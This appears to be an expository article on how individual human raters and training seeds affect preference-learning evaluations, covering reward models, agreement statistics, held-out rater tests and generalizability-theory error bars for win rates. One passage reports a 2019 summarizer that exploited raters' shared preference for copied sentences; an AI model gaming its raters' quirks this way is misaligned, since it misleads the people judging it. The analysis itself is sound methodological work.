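# Robustness of preference-learning evaluations to differences between individual human raters

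## How raters and random seeds enter a preference-learning result

Preference learning is a family of methods that train a model on human judgements of which output is better. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns a language model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. Developers use preference learning where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. People usually judge the finished model too, by comparing its answers with those of an older one. Raters, the people who compare or score outputs, can therefore affect both training and evaluation. They differ in taste and strictness, so one group may see an improvement where another sees none. Training is also random, so the same labels and settings give a somewhat different model on each run.

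### From comparisons to a win rate

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a retrained version of its language model GPT-3, is a convenient example because it includes every step. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report hiring about 40 contractors, whom they chose with a screening test. These raters wrote sample answers, which the team used to fine-tune GPT-3 (continue its training on a small, specialised set of examples). The raters then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt (a user's request to the model). A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, but they are not independent evidence. Comparisons from the same ranking are so strongly correlated that when the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the next model, which was trained on them, overfit after a single pass.

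The team then fitted a reward model to the comparisons. This network takes a prompt and an output and returns a number, which is higher for outputs that raters are more likely to choose. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the language model to produce outputs with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned starting point.

For the main evaluation, the contractors again compared outputs, this time on prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. The usual summary of such comparisons is the win rate, the share in which raters prefer the new model's output to a baseline's. InstructGPT's win rate against a GPT-3 of the same size was 85%, give or take 3 points. The same pool of people therefore supplied the training labels and most of the evaluation judgments. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns the model with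 a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not with "human values" at large.

### One scale for everybody

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. Write $r(x, y)$ for the reward of output $y$ on prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

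Equal rewards give a predicted probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Because the prediction depends only on the difference, adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it, so comparisons can't be used to determine the absolute level of a reward.

The formula has no term for the rater. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it therefore "implicitly assumes homogeneous feedback", as if one preference mechanism produced every label. A common fix gives each rater $j$ a precision $\beta_j$, which multiplies the reward difference. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) call it a rationality coefficient in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. With a reward difference of 1, a rater with $\beta_j = 2$ picks the better output 88% of the time, and a rater with $\beta_j = 0.5$ picks it only 62% of the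 time. This accounts for differences in how careful raters are, but not for a rater who likes short answers when colleagues like long ones, because $\beta_j$ is never negative and all raters still share one ordering of the outputs.

Suppose that in one dataset 60% of raters always choose the longer answer and 40% always choose the shorter, while in another every rater chooses the longer answer 60% of the time. Without the raters' identities, the two datasets look alike, and the fitted reward difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ for both. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that pairwise choices alone do not identify the distribution of preferences when there are several types of rater. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result of pooling comparisons as an aggregation rule that depends partly on how the developers sampled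 their raters.

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons in one step, by treating the model itself as a reward function:

$$r(x, y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives output $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the model before this training, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method keeps the trained model close to the original. An output has a high implied reward if training has made it much more likely. The last term is equal for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO removes a training stage but still uses a single reward scale.

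### Where chance comes in

If the InstructGPT team had repeated the whole project with the same method, it might have hired different training raters (those whose labels train the model), and those raters might have seen different prompts. The training run would have used a different seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, and different judging raters might have evaluated the finished model. Each of these differences could change the win rate.

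The random seed is the easiest source of variation to test, and researchers vary it most often. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training runs that used the same data and settings and differed only in the seed, which set some initial weights and the order of the training data. Each run was scored on the same 1,000 questions. The usual error bar for a benchmark of that size is about 3.4 percentage points either way, which accounts for chance in the choice of questions. The spread between runs was roughly twice as large. That ratio comes from one project in one language and may not hold elsewhere, but it is a reason to be cautious about a small gain from a single run.

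How much the seed affects the result also depends on the training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared three seeds and found DPO generally less sensitive to them than GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains on outputs the model samples during training. That sampling adds another source of randomness, which is a plausible reason for the difference.

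A gain that holds across random seeds can still fail to hold across raters. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), DPO improved on its own starting model in each of five seeds, and the gains varied by much less than their average size. This is good evidence that the improvement did not come from one lucky run. It doesn't show whether the improvement would hold with other raters, because runs that differ only in their seed share the same labels. If the raters who label the data like long answers, all five models will learn to give long answers, and those raters will prefer all five, but raters who prefer short answers might reject them all.

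A hundred raters may also agree that one model beats the baseline, even though another run of the same method might produce a model that does not. A small DPO experiment in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compared training on prompts that split an ensemble of judges with training on randomly chosen prompts. The advantage of the first method was 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 across three seeds. A single run could therefore have shown a clear advantage or almost none. More judgements of that one pair of models would have made the estimate for that pair more precise, but would not have revealed the variation between seeds.

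### Leniency and the rater-by-system effect

Raters can differ in two ways that affect the result very differently. Leniency is a rater's tendency to score everything higher or lower than other raters do. The rater-by-system effect is a tendency to favour one of the compared systems more than other raters do. For example, two invented raters, Ana and Ben, might score a new model and a baseline from 1 to 7.

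| Case | Rater | New model | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency only | Ana | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Leniency only | Ben | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Leniency and rater-by-system effect | Ana | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| Leniency and rater-by-system effect | Ben | 3 | 4 | −1 |

In both cases, Ana's scores average two points higher than Ben's, and the new model leads the baseline by an average of one point. When the raters differ only in leniency, subtracting each rater's baseline score from their score for the new model removes the effect of Ana's leniency and leaves +1 for both. In the other case, the subtraction leaves +3 for Ana and −1 for Ben. The one-point average then matches neither rater, and replacing Ana with a second rater like Ben would put the new model one point behind the baseline.

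A rater's leniency cancels only if that rater scores both systems. If Ana had scored only the new model and Ben only the baseline, the new model would have led by 6 − 3 = 3 points in the leniency-only scores. If they had swapped systems, it would have lost by one point.

Educational testing has modelled leniency for decades, usually under the opposite name, severity. The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries, in the form

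$$\log \frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_j - \delta_d - \tau_c,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_j$ the severity of rater $j$, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of scoring well on dimension $d$ (one of the qualities under assessment), and $\tau_c$ the threshold between neighbouring scores. For two summaries that the same rater scores on the same dimension, everything except $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ cancels. Where different raters scored them, an analyst can estimate the severities and subtract them, provided the ratings overlap enough to link the raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, make this kind of correction to human ratings from OpenAI's earlier work on summarization.

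The correction gives each rater one severity for everything they rate. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls that assumption potentially unrealistic when a rater's bias varies with what is being assessed. Ben, in the lower half of the table, is such a rater, and a single severity would not correct his preference for the baseline.

Pairwise choices avoid the problem of leniency, since a rater who picks one of two outputs cannot be generous to both, but they do not reduce the rater-by-system effect.

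### Crossed and nested designs

Ana and Ben each scored both systems, so raters are crossed with systems. In a crossed design, every rater scores outputs at every level of the other factor, whether that factor is the system, the prompt or the seed, while in a nested design each rater scores outputs at only one level. Studies of test scores often mix the two. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), the same raters scored both types of writing task, but each task belonged to only one type, so tasks were nested within type.

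The choice between a crossed and a nested design determines which causes an analyst can separate in training runs. With three training raters and three seeds, a crossed design takes nine runs, one for each combination. A nested design might take three, each with its own rater and seed. If the second run performs worst, the analyst can't tell whether the rater or the seed caused it.

Nesting also affects what counts as a separate observation. The DPO experiment with the three uneven advantages used 120 evaluation prompts for each trained model. Its analysis treats these as repeated measurements within a model, so the experiment has three independent results, not 360.

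### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of how much raters differ is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same output. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had supplied no training labels agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

Agreement rates between raters are hard to interpret without the rate that guessing would give. Kaufmann and colleagues recount that in early work by Ziegler and colleagues, researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing among four outputs. In a later project by Stiennon and colleagues, which compared two outputs at a time, the figure was 73%. Random choice gives 25% agreement among four options and 50% between two. As a share of the possible improvement over guessing, the two results are therefore nearly equal, at $(60 - 25)/75 \approx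 0.47$ and $(73 - 50)/50 = 0.46$.

Cohen's kappa makes the same correction for two raters but takes their habits into account. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect from two raters who choose independently, each at their own usual rates, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Here are two invented sets of 100 comparisons between a new model and a baseline.

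| Choices of the two raters | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the new model | 65 | 35 |
| Only rater 1 prefers the new model | 15 | 25 |
| Only rater 2 prefers the new model | 10 | 0 |
| Both prefer the baseline | 10 | 40 |

The agreement rate is 75% in both sets. In set A, rater 1 prefers the new model 80% of the time and rater 2 does so 75% of the time, so $p_e = 0.80 \times 0.75 + 0.20 \times 0.25 = 0.65$ and $\kappa = 0.10/0.35 \approx 0.29$. In set B the rates are 60% and 35%, which gives $p_e = 0.47$ and $\kappa \approx 0.53$. Set B looks better by kappa, but its raters disagree about which system wins. The agreement rate and kappa don't distinguish scattered disagreements from those that all run in one direction, and a rater-by-system effect consists of the second kind.

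Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha corrects agreement for chance, but it works with any number of raters. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be computed with missing ratings, so it suits projects where each rater sees only a fraction of the prompts. On an ordered scale, it can treat ratings of 6 and 7 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 7. Both statistics measure agreement between raters, not whether the new model is better.

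### Four views of the differences

InstructGPT's evaluation reflects the view that developers can pool many raters' judgements and then check that held-out raters, who supplied no training labels, also prefer the new model. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, treats raters as draws from a larger "universe" and so counts their variance as part of the result's error. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) applies this theory to a test for teachers. Others think an evaluation should report the differences between raters. Liu and colleagues, for example, call variation between users in one preference dataset a scientific signal and not a nuisance. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) would first check whether each rater answers equivalent questions consistently, because some labels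 may express no preference at all.

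## The view that pooled judgements and tests on new raters are enough

Developers who hold this view want a model that people in general prefer, and they treat any single rater's judgements as a noisy measure of that preference. They screen applicants and keep the careful ones. They measure how often raters agree with each other and with the researchers, to check whether everyone understands the task the same way. They pool the labels so that one person's lapses and quirks have little effect. Finally, they show the finished model to held-out raters, who had no part in the training. If these raters also prefer the new model, the developers conclude that it has learned more than the tastes of its training raters and see no need to report results for each rater.

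The last step is attractive because it tests the worry directly. Unlike a statistical model of raters, a held-out test requires no assumptions about how raters vary, only some new people. It also takes far fewer resources than training a separate model for each rater. OpenAI developed the procedure over three projects between 2019 and 2022.

### A large win that the researchers distrusted

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters from Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. Scale had a few trusted raters label a set of items, kept the ones they agreed on, and mixed these unmarked into the freelancers' work. It removed freelancers who did badly on those items.

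To check the labels, two researchers labelled 100 items that several raters had already answered. The researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time on which story continuation was happiest and 61% of the time on the Reddit summaries. The main text reports agreement between researchers and raters as 38% and 46% on the two tasks, but the appendix gives those figures for pairs of raters, and 44% and 38% for a researcher and a rater. The appendix is probably right, since it describes the procedure and gives margins of error. In either version, raters agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other.

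The evaluation of the summaries used the majority choice of three raters on each of 1,024 texts. The majority preferred the trained model's summary to one written by a human for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. The researchers found this worrying, even though it is an overwhelming win by the usual standard, because the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the text. The raters even slightly preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences.

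Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters looked mainly for copying, which is quick to check and usually keeps a summary accurate. The instructions hadn't told raters to penalise copying. A majority vote can correct one rater's mistake, but not a habit that most raters share. The team called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it, since training encourages the model to exploit any quirk in how they label.

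### Closer supervision

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) responded by working much more closely with their raters. New raters went through paid training. On some training comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before seeing the original post and comparing two summaries, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare raters, discuss disagreements with them and dismiss the weakest.

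Raters now agreed with researchers 77% (±2 points) of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% (±4 points) of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so a rater seems to have matched a researcher's choice about as often as a second researcher would have. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may often have revealed something one of them had overlooked, but some researchers may also have simply given way to their colleagues.

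The project also offers some direct evidence for pooling. Where enough raters had labelled the same comparisons, replacing one rater's choice with the most common choice of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. That is roughly what would happen if every comparison had one right answer and people missed it independently. Two people who find the right answer with probabilities $a$ and $b$ agree with probability

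$$ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

If researchers agree with each other 73% of the time, each must be right about 83.9% of the time. Agreement of 72% between a rater and a researcher then implies that a rater is right about 82.4% of the time. Two raters should therefore agree 71% of the time, and a majority of three should agree with a researcher 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured 72% for the first and 77% for the second. This is the result a defender of pooling would hope for, though the match is only rough because the figures come from somewhat different sets of comparisons.

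Leaving out raters with poor agreement rates did not improve the reward model, and low-confidence labels were still better to include than to omit. The team therefore spent its money on covering more comparisons, usually with one label each. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT. In both projects, the reward model did most of the pooling by fitting one scale to labels that different people gave to different pairs. With only one label on a pair, nobody can tell whether a second rater would have chosen the other output.

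### Screening, and agreement since 2020

InstructGPT needed raters for a much wider range of requests, some of them on sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues asked applicants to flag sensitive text and rank model outputs, then compared the results with their own labels. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the team scored from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The team aimed for 75% agreement with its labels and an average writing score of 6, but used its judgement to make the final choice.

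A test like this selects people who already judge as the researchers do, so selection may explain some of the agreement among the chosen raters. It can't explain all of it, because the held-out raters took no screening test and their agreement rate was still almost 5 points higher than the training raters'. The reason for this gap is unclear, but easier comparisons alone could produce it, since agreement in the summarization project varied by about 20 points depending on the rater and the comparison.

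Raters in a more recent project agreed about as often. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, had three doctoral students compare pairs of answers to 300 Chinese prompts, allowing ties. Pairs of students agreed on 77%, 79% and 80% of the prompts. GPT-4 produced the preference labels in the team's dataset, and the students' choices served as a check on labels of that kind. GPT-4 agreed with the individual students 79%, 89% and 84% of the time. This is a test on new raters of a sort, but it tests the labels rather than a model trained on them. The six language models in the study agreed with each other 90% to 96% of the time, more often than any of them agreed with most of the students. This may partly reflect tendencies the models share, much as the 2019 raters shared a preference for copied sentences.

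The table gives each agreement rate and, in brackets, its share of the possible improvement over guessing, ignoring ties. The rows for the 2019 project are based on its appendix.

| Project | Options | Two raters | Researcher and rater | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, stories | 4 | 38% (0.17) | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 4 | 46% (0.28) | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
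| Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | 72% (0.44) | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |
| Ouyang and colleagues, training raters | 2 | 72.6% (0.45) | – | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues, held-out raters | 2 | 77.3% (0.55) | – | – |
| Jin and colleagues | 2 or a tie | 77–80% | – | – |

The researchers' corrected rates barely changed between 2019 and 2020, but the raters improved sharply. This suggests that training and supervision brought the raters up to the researchers' level and that the task had not become much easier. None of these rates separates differences in taste from a rater's own inconsistency.

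### InstructGPT's tests on new raters

Ouyang and colleagues tested for dependence on particular raters in two ways. The first test used the reward model and the existing training labels:

1. They divided the training raters into five groups, each with roughly the same amount of comparison data.
2. They trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the comparisons from four groups.
3. They counted how often it gave the higher reward to the output that raters in the fifth group had preferred.
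4. They repeated this until each group had been the fifth, and used three seeds.

The reward models predicted the choices of raters in their own training groups with 72.4% accuracy (±0.4 points) and those of raters in the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy (±0.9 points). The paper's appendix reverses the labels, giving 72.4% as the "inter-group" accuracy and 69.6% as the "intra-group" accuracy. This is most likely a mistake, because the main text says that accuracy was lower for the held-out group, which is also the expected result.

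The 2.8-point loss is larger than the margins of error on the two figures, so the reward models probably did learn something specific to their training raters, but not much. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the models' lead over guessing fell from 22.4 points to 19.6, so they kept about seven-eighths of it.

For the second test, the team hired new raters through the same vendors, without giving them the screening test, and had them compare outputs from the finished models. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training raters had, and the ranking of the systems was similar. The paper graphs win rates for each group of raters as a whole. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the models are not simply overfitting to the preferences of their training raters.

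That conclusion is reasonable for the comparison they made. Most people who wanted an instruction followed would prefer a model that follows it to one that often doesn't, whatever they think about length or tone. With a win rate of 85%, a moderate rater-by-system effect would not change the winner for most raters. But if a developer compares two versions of a competent assistant and finds a win rate of 54%, a modest difference in taste between two groups of raters could reverse the result. InstructGPT's success on its held-out test is therefore weak evidence that a small gain would hold up with new raters.

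The new raters were also not very different from the old ones. In the reward-model test, all five groups had passed the same screening. The held-out judging raters had not, but they came from the same vendors. Of the 19 project raters who answered a survey about themselves, about three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues add that raters' preferences depend partly on the written instructions and on being paid for the work. Those influences may stay the same when new people do the same job for the same client. The team calls the experiment preliminary and asks for studies of broader groups of users, and of prompts on which people disagree about what the model should do.

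### What an average can hide

A held-out test that reports one figure for a whole group can also hide poor predictions for one rater. Suppose that 40 raters contributed equally to the reward-model test. If the model predicted 39 of them with 70.6% accuracy and the other with 30%, the average would be 69.6%, the published figure. The rater who disagreed with the model most of the time would have lowered the average by about one point, which is roughly the average's margin of error.

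Agreement rates have the same weakness. As in the earlier example of long and short answers, a 20% share of dissenting choices in every comparison could come from the same people each time or from everyone occasionally. In both cases, if the developers draw raters at random for each comparison, two raters agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$) and a majority of three sides with the larger group 90% of the time. The good fit between the summarization figures and the "one right answer" model therefore doesn't prove that there was one right answer for everybody, because the fit would be equally good if a fixed minority of raters had consistently wanted something else.

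To tell the cases apart, developers need to know who gave each label, and they need enough labels from each person to distinguish a real difference from chance. Defenders of pooling can argue that one dissenter in 40 should not decide whether a model is better, which is fair if the aim is to please most users. But they then accept that the evaluation supports a claim about the average rater, and that some people may have good reason to prefer the old model.

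### Tests on new annotators outside preference learning

Researchers who build question-answering datasets have run stricter versions of the held-out test, with much less reassuring results. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three crowdsourced datasets. They compared ordinary random splits, in which the same workers' examples appear in both the training and test sets, with annotator-disjoint splits, in which no worker contributes to both.

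On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by 84 workers, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 percentage points in all five splits that held out a group of five workers. On CommonsenseQA, it fell in two splits and rose in three, but results varied so much between runs that the changes are hard to interpret. On MNLI, a far larger dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell in three splits and rose in two, never changing by more than 5 points.

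A new worker's questions may just be harder. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific worker at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that worker's examples into the training set while keeping its total size constant. If the questions were simply hard, these examples should have made little difference. Accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had been unfamiliar with the worker, but it barely changed on MNLI. The team therefore concludes that OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA suffer from annotator bias, although the evidence for CommonsenseQA comes mainly from this experiment and not from the splits.

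In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on TVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about television clips. Their language model was given the questions and answers but no video, so any accuracy above the 20% expected by chance came from clues in the wording. When the training and test sets both included questions from the ten most prolific workers, accuracy was 50.6%. The team then trained the model on questions from nine of these workers and tested it on the tenth worker's questions, repeating this for each worker. Accuracy was 2 to 21 points lower than 50.6% for nine of the ten workers and 23 points higher for the other.

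The average change is a loss of about 8 points, but hardly any of the ten workers had a change close to that. Not all of the losses come from unfamiliarity. The model scored about 30% on questions from the two workers with the largest losses. When Yang and colleagues trained it on questions from those same two workers, it scored 25% and 31%, so their questions were hard to guess whoever supplied the training data. By contrast, the model scored 64.5% on a third worker's questions after training on others by the same person, and about 49% after training on the other nine workers.

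Both teams recommend annotator-disjoint test sets, which supports the practice of testing on new raters. Their results also show that a model can fail such a test badly. They don't show that preference models fail to the same degree, because the workers in these studies wrote the examples, so a model could learn their vocabulary and habits from the text. Geva and colleagues trained a model to identify the most prolific workers from their writing, and it performed well on two of the datasets. Raters who only choose between outputs reveal much less about themselves, since a language model writes the text. That may explain why InstructGPT's reward models lost 2.8 points on new raters while the OpenBookQA model lost 12 or more, but the tasks and models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

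Preference data are in one respect harder to repair than question-answering data. A question-answering model can learn several writers' styles at once, so adding a few examples from a new writer helps with that writer and need not hurt performance on the others. But if two raters choose opposite outputs for the same prompt, a reward model that gives each output a single score can match only one of them. Adding the second rater's labels to the training set moves the scores towards that rater's preferences and away from the first rater's.

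## The view that raters are a sample and add their own error

When OpenAI tested InstructGPT on new raters, it used only one new group. A different vendor would have supplied different raters, and the win rate would probably have been slightly different. On the statistical view, the error bar should show how much the result would vary across all the groups a developer could have hired.

Researchers already treat the prompts in an evaluation as a sample of the requests users might make, so they report an error bar that accounts for chance in which prompts were chosen. Some do the same for seeds. On this view, raters should be treated the same way if the claim is that people in general prefer the new model, because the raters are then a sample of people in general. An error bar that covers only the prompts supports the narrower claim that these particular raters would also prefer the model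 on other prompts.

Published error bars often cover only one source of random variation. The error estimate in *MetroLLM-Bench* (2026), a test of language models for transit kiosks, accounts only for the choice of test cases. *MetroLLM-Bench* reports the variation between training seeds separately and warns that the two analyses are not combined. The spread between seeds was 3.96 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.09 points for the 27-billion-parameter model. These figures are rough because each model had only two or three seeds, but they suggest that a developer can't safely assume that one model's seed variance applies to another.

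### Generalizability theory

The tools for combining several sources of error come from psychology and education. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced generalizability theory in a 1963 article, although, as Brennan and Liao note in *Generalizability Theory References* (2020), most researchers trace it to a 1972 book. Older test theory divided a score into a true value and a single error term. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, consider this too crude because a person's score could have differed with another version of the test, on another day or with another examiner.

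The theory calls each of these sources of variation a facet. A person's universe score is their average score over all the conditions the test's user would accept as equally good. The error is the difference between the observed score and this average, and the theory divides the variance of the error among the facets. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, worked out the two-facet case, which a developer faces when both raters and seeds vary.

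A researcher first runs a generalizability study, preferably with a crossed design, to estimate how much variance comes from each facet. The researcher then uses these estimates in a decision study to choose how many raters, test versions or occasions the real measurement needs. Averaging over four raters instead of one cuts the variance due to raters to a quarter, but does not reduce the variance due to test versions.

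Shavelson and Webb give an example with 20 survivors of a disaster. Two interviewers each interviewed every survivor, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety.

| Source of variation | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Survivors | 1.84 |
| Raters | 0.21 |
| Interviewers | 0.49 |
| Survivor by rater | 0.27 |
| Survivor by interviewer | 1.82 |
| Rater by interviewer | 0.03 |
| Everything else | 1.58 |

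If the aim is to find out which survivors are more anxious than others, only the terms that affect survivors differently count as error. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between survivors:

$$\frac{1.84}{1.84 + 0.27/2 + 1.82/2 + 1.58/4} \approx 0.56.$$

Doubling the raters would raise it to only 0.61. Doubling the interviewers would raise it to 0.70, more than the 0.67 possible with two interviewers and unlimited raters. The survivors' scores depended heavily on who interviewed them, and more careful scoring afterwards could not correct for that.

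This calculation leaves out the variance due to overall differences between raters and between interviewers. A strict rater lowers every survivor's score equally, so their order doesn't change. But if a clinic treated everyone above a fixed score, strictness would affect who received treatment. Including this variance lowers the coefficient to 0.51.

In preference learning, the systems being compared take the place of the survivors. Leniency is then the overall variance between raters, and the rater-by-system effect corresponds to the survivor-by-rater term. This distinction helps in interpreting reports that raters account for a large share of the variance. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models in second-language education, 27–33% of the variance in ratings came from rater severity. This is important for the project because it compared average ratings with fixed targets,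 but it would matter much less in a comparison of two systems scored by the same raters.

### The error in a win rate

The same reasoning gives an error bar for a win rate. Suppose that several raters compare a new model with a baseline. The developer has trained the new model with several seeds, each rater judges the model from each seed equally often, and every judgement uses a fresh prompt. Score a judgement as 1 if the rater prefers the new model and 0 otherwise. That score equals the overall win rate, plus the rater's departure from it, plus the seed's departure from it, plus a remainder that includes the effect of the prompt. If these parts are independent, the variance of the measured win rate is

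$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judgement}}}{N},$$

with $R$ raters, $S$ seeds and $N$ judgements. Since no prompt appears twice, $N$ is also the number of prompts. Leniency can't affect a pairwise choice, so the rater variance here comes from the rater-by-system effect. The formula also assumes that there is no rater-by-seed effect, which would exist if some raters liked one training run more than other raters did. That effect would add its own variance divided by $RS$.

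In an invented example, 5 raters make 1,000 judgements of models from 3 seeds, and the new model wins 56% of the time. The standard deviations are 0.08 for raters, 0.03 for seeds and 0.5 for judgements. The 0.08 means that if the new model's long-run win rates with different raters follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie between 48% and 64%. The 0.5 hardly depends on the project, because any yes-or-no outcome with a probability near one half has a standard deviation near 0.5.

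An analyst who counts only the judgements gets a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.016$. The lead over 50% is then about 3.8 standard errors (this ratio is called $z$), far above the usual threshold of 1.96. The full formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08^2}{5} + \frac{0.03^2}{3} + \frac{0.5^2}{1000}} = \sqrt{0.00128 + 0.00030 + 0.00025} \approx 0.043,$$

so $z$ is about 1.4. The 95% interval widens from 53–59% to 48–64%, and the developer can no longer rule out that people on the whole prefer the baseline. The 1,000 judgements are worth about as much as 140 judgements that each came from a different rater and a different training run.

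The raters contribute 70% of the variance in this example, so collecting more judgements from the same people hardly helps.

| Change to the plan | Raters | Seeds | Judgements | Standard error | $z$ at 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.043 | 1.4 |
| Twice the judgements | 5 | 3 | 2,000 | 0.041 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited judgements | 5 | 3 | – | 0.040 | 1.5 |
| Twice the seeds | 5 | 6 | 1,000 | 0.041 | 1.5 |
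| Twice the raters | 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.035 | 1.7 |
| Enough raters to reach 1.96 | 17 | 3 | 1,000 | 0.030 | 2.0 |

Ten raters with 100 judgements each are therefore better than five with 400 each, even though they make half as many judgements. By contrast, a win rate of 85%, like InstructGPT's, would still be about 8 standard errors above 50% with the original five raters.

The weak point of the calculation is the figure of 0.08. Shavelson and Webb call estimated variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory because they are unstable at the usual sample sizes. Suppose the analyst had estimated 0.08 from the five raters. Even if each rater's long-run win rate were known exactly, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from about 0.05 to 0.23. The standard error of the win rate could then be anywhere from 0.032 to 0.106. In this example, the ordinary error bar is too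 small by a factor of at least two, but five raters are too few to determine how much larger the factor is. The threshold of 1.96 is also too lenient when the variances are estimated from so few raters and seeds.

### A leaderboard that depended on three raters

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this problem in their own benchmark. Eight language models each expressed the emotion of Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers each rated all eight models' answers to 290 sentences on a scale of 1 to 5, which gave 6,960 ratings. The models' average scores ranged from 3.33 to 3.67.

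Sadab and Sakhawat first ran the usual analysis, which averages the raters' scores and tests whether the models differ by more than the leftover noise would produce. The test statistic, F, should be near 1 if the models are equally good. It was 18.62, and 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. They then compared the same differences with the rater-by-system variation, which is the right comparison if the three raters stand for a larger population, and F fell to 0.59. When they treated each rater as a single observation, none of the 28 pairs differed significantly.

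The raters also differed greatly in leniency, with average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The crossed design cancels those differences, but it does not cancel the raters' preferences for different models. One rater gave an extra 0.33 points for each additional emoji and another gave 0.09, while the third had no clear preference for longer answers. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first when Sadab and Sakhawat left out one rater and last when they left out another.

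In their decision study, the generalizability coefficient for the models' average scores was 0.336, below the conventional target of 0.8. They calculate that a reliable ranking with the same 290 sentences would take 27 raters. With three raters, no number of sentences would be enough, because the rater-by-system variance is divided only by the number of raters.

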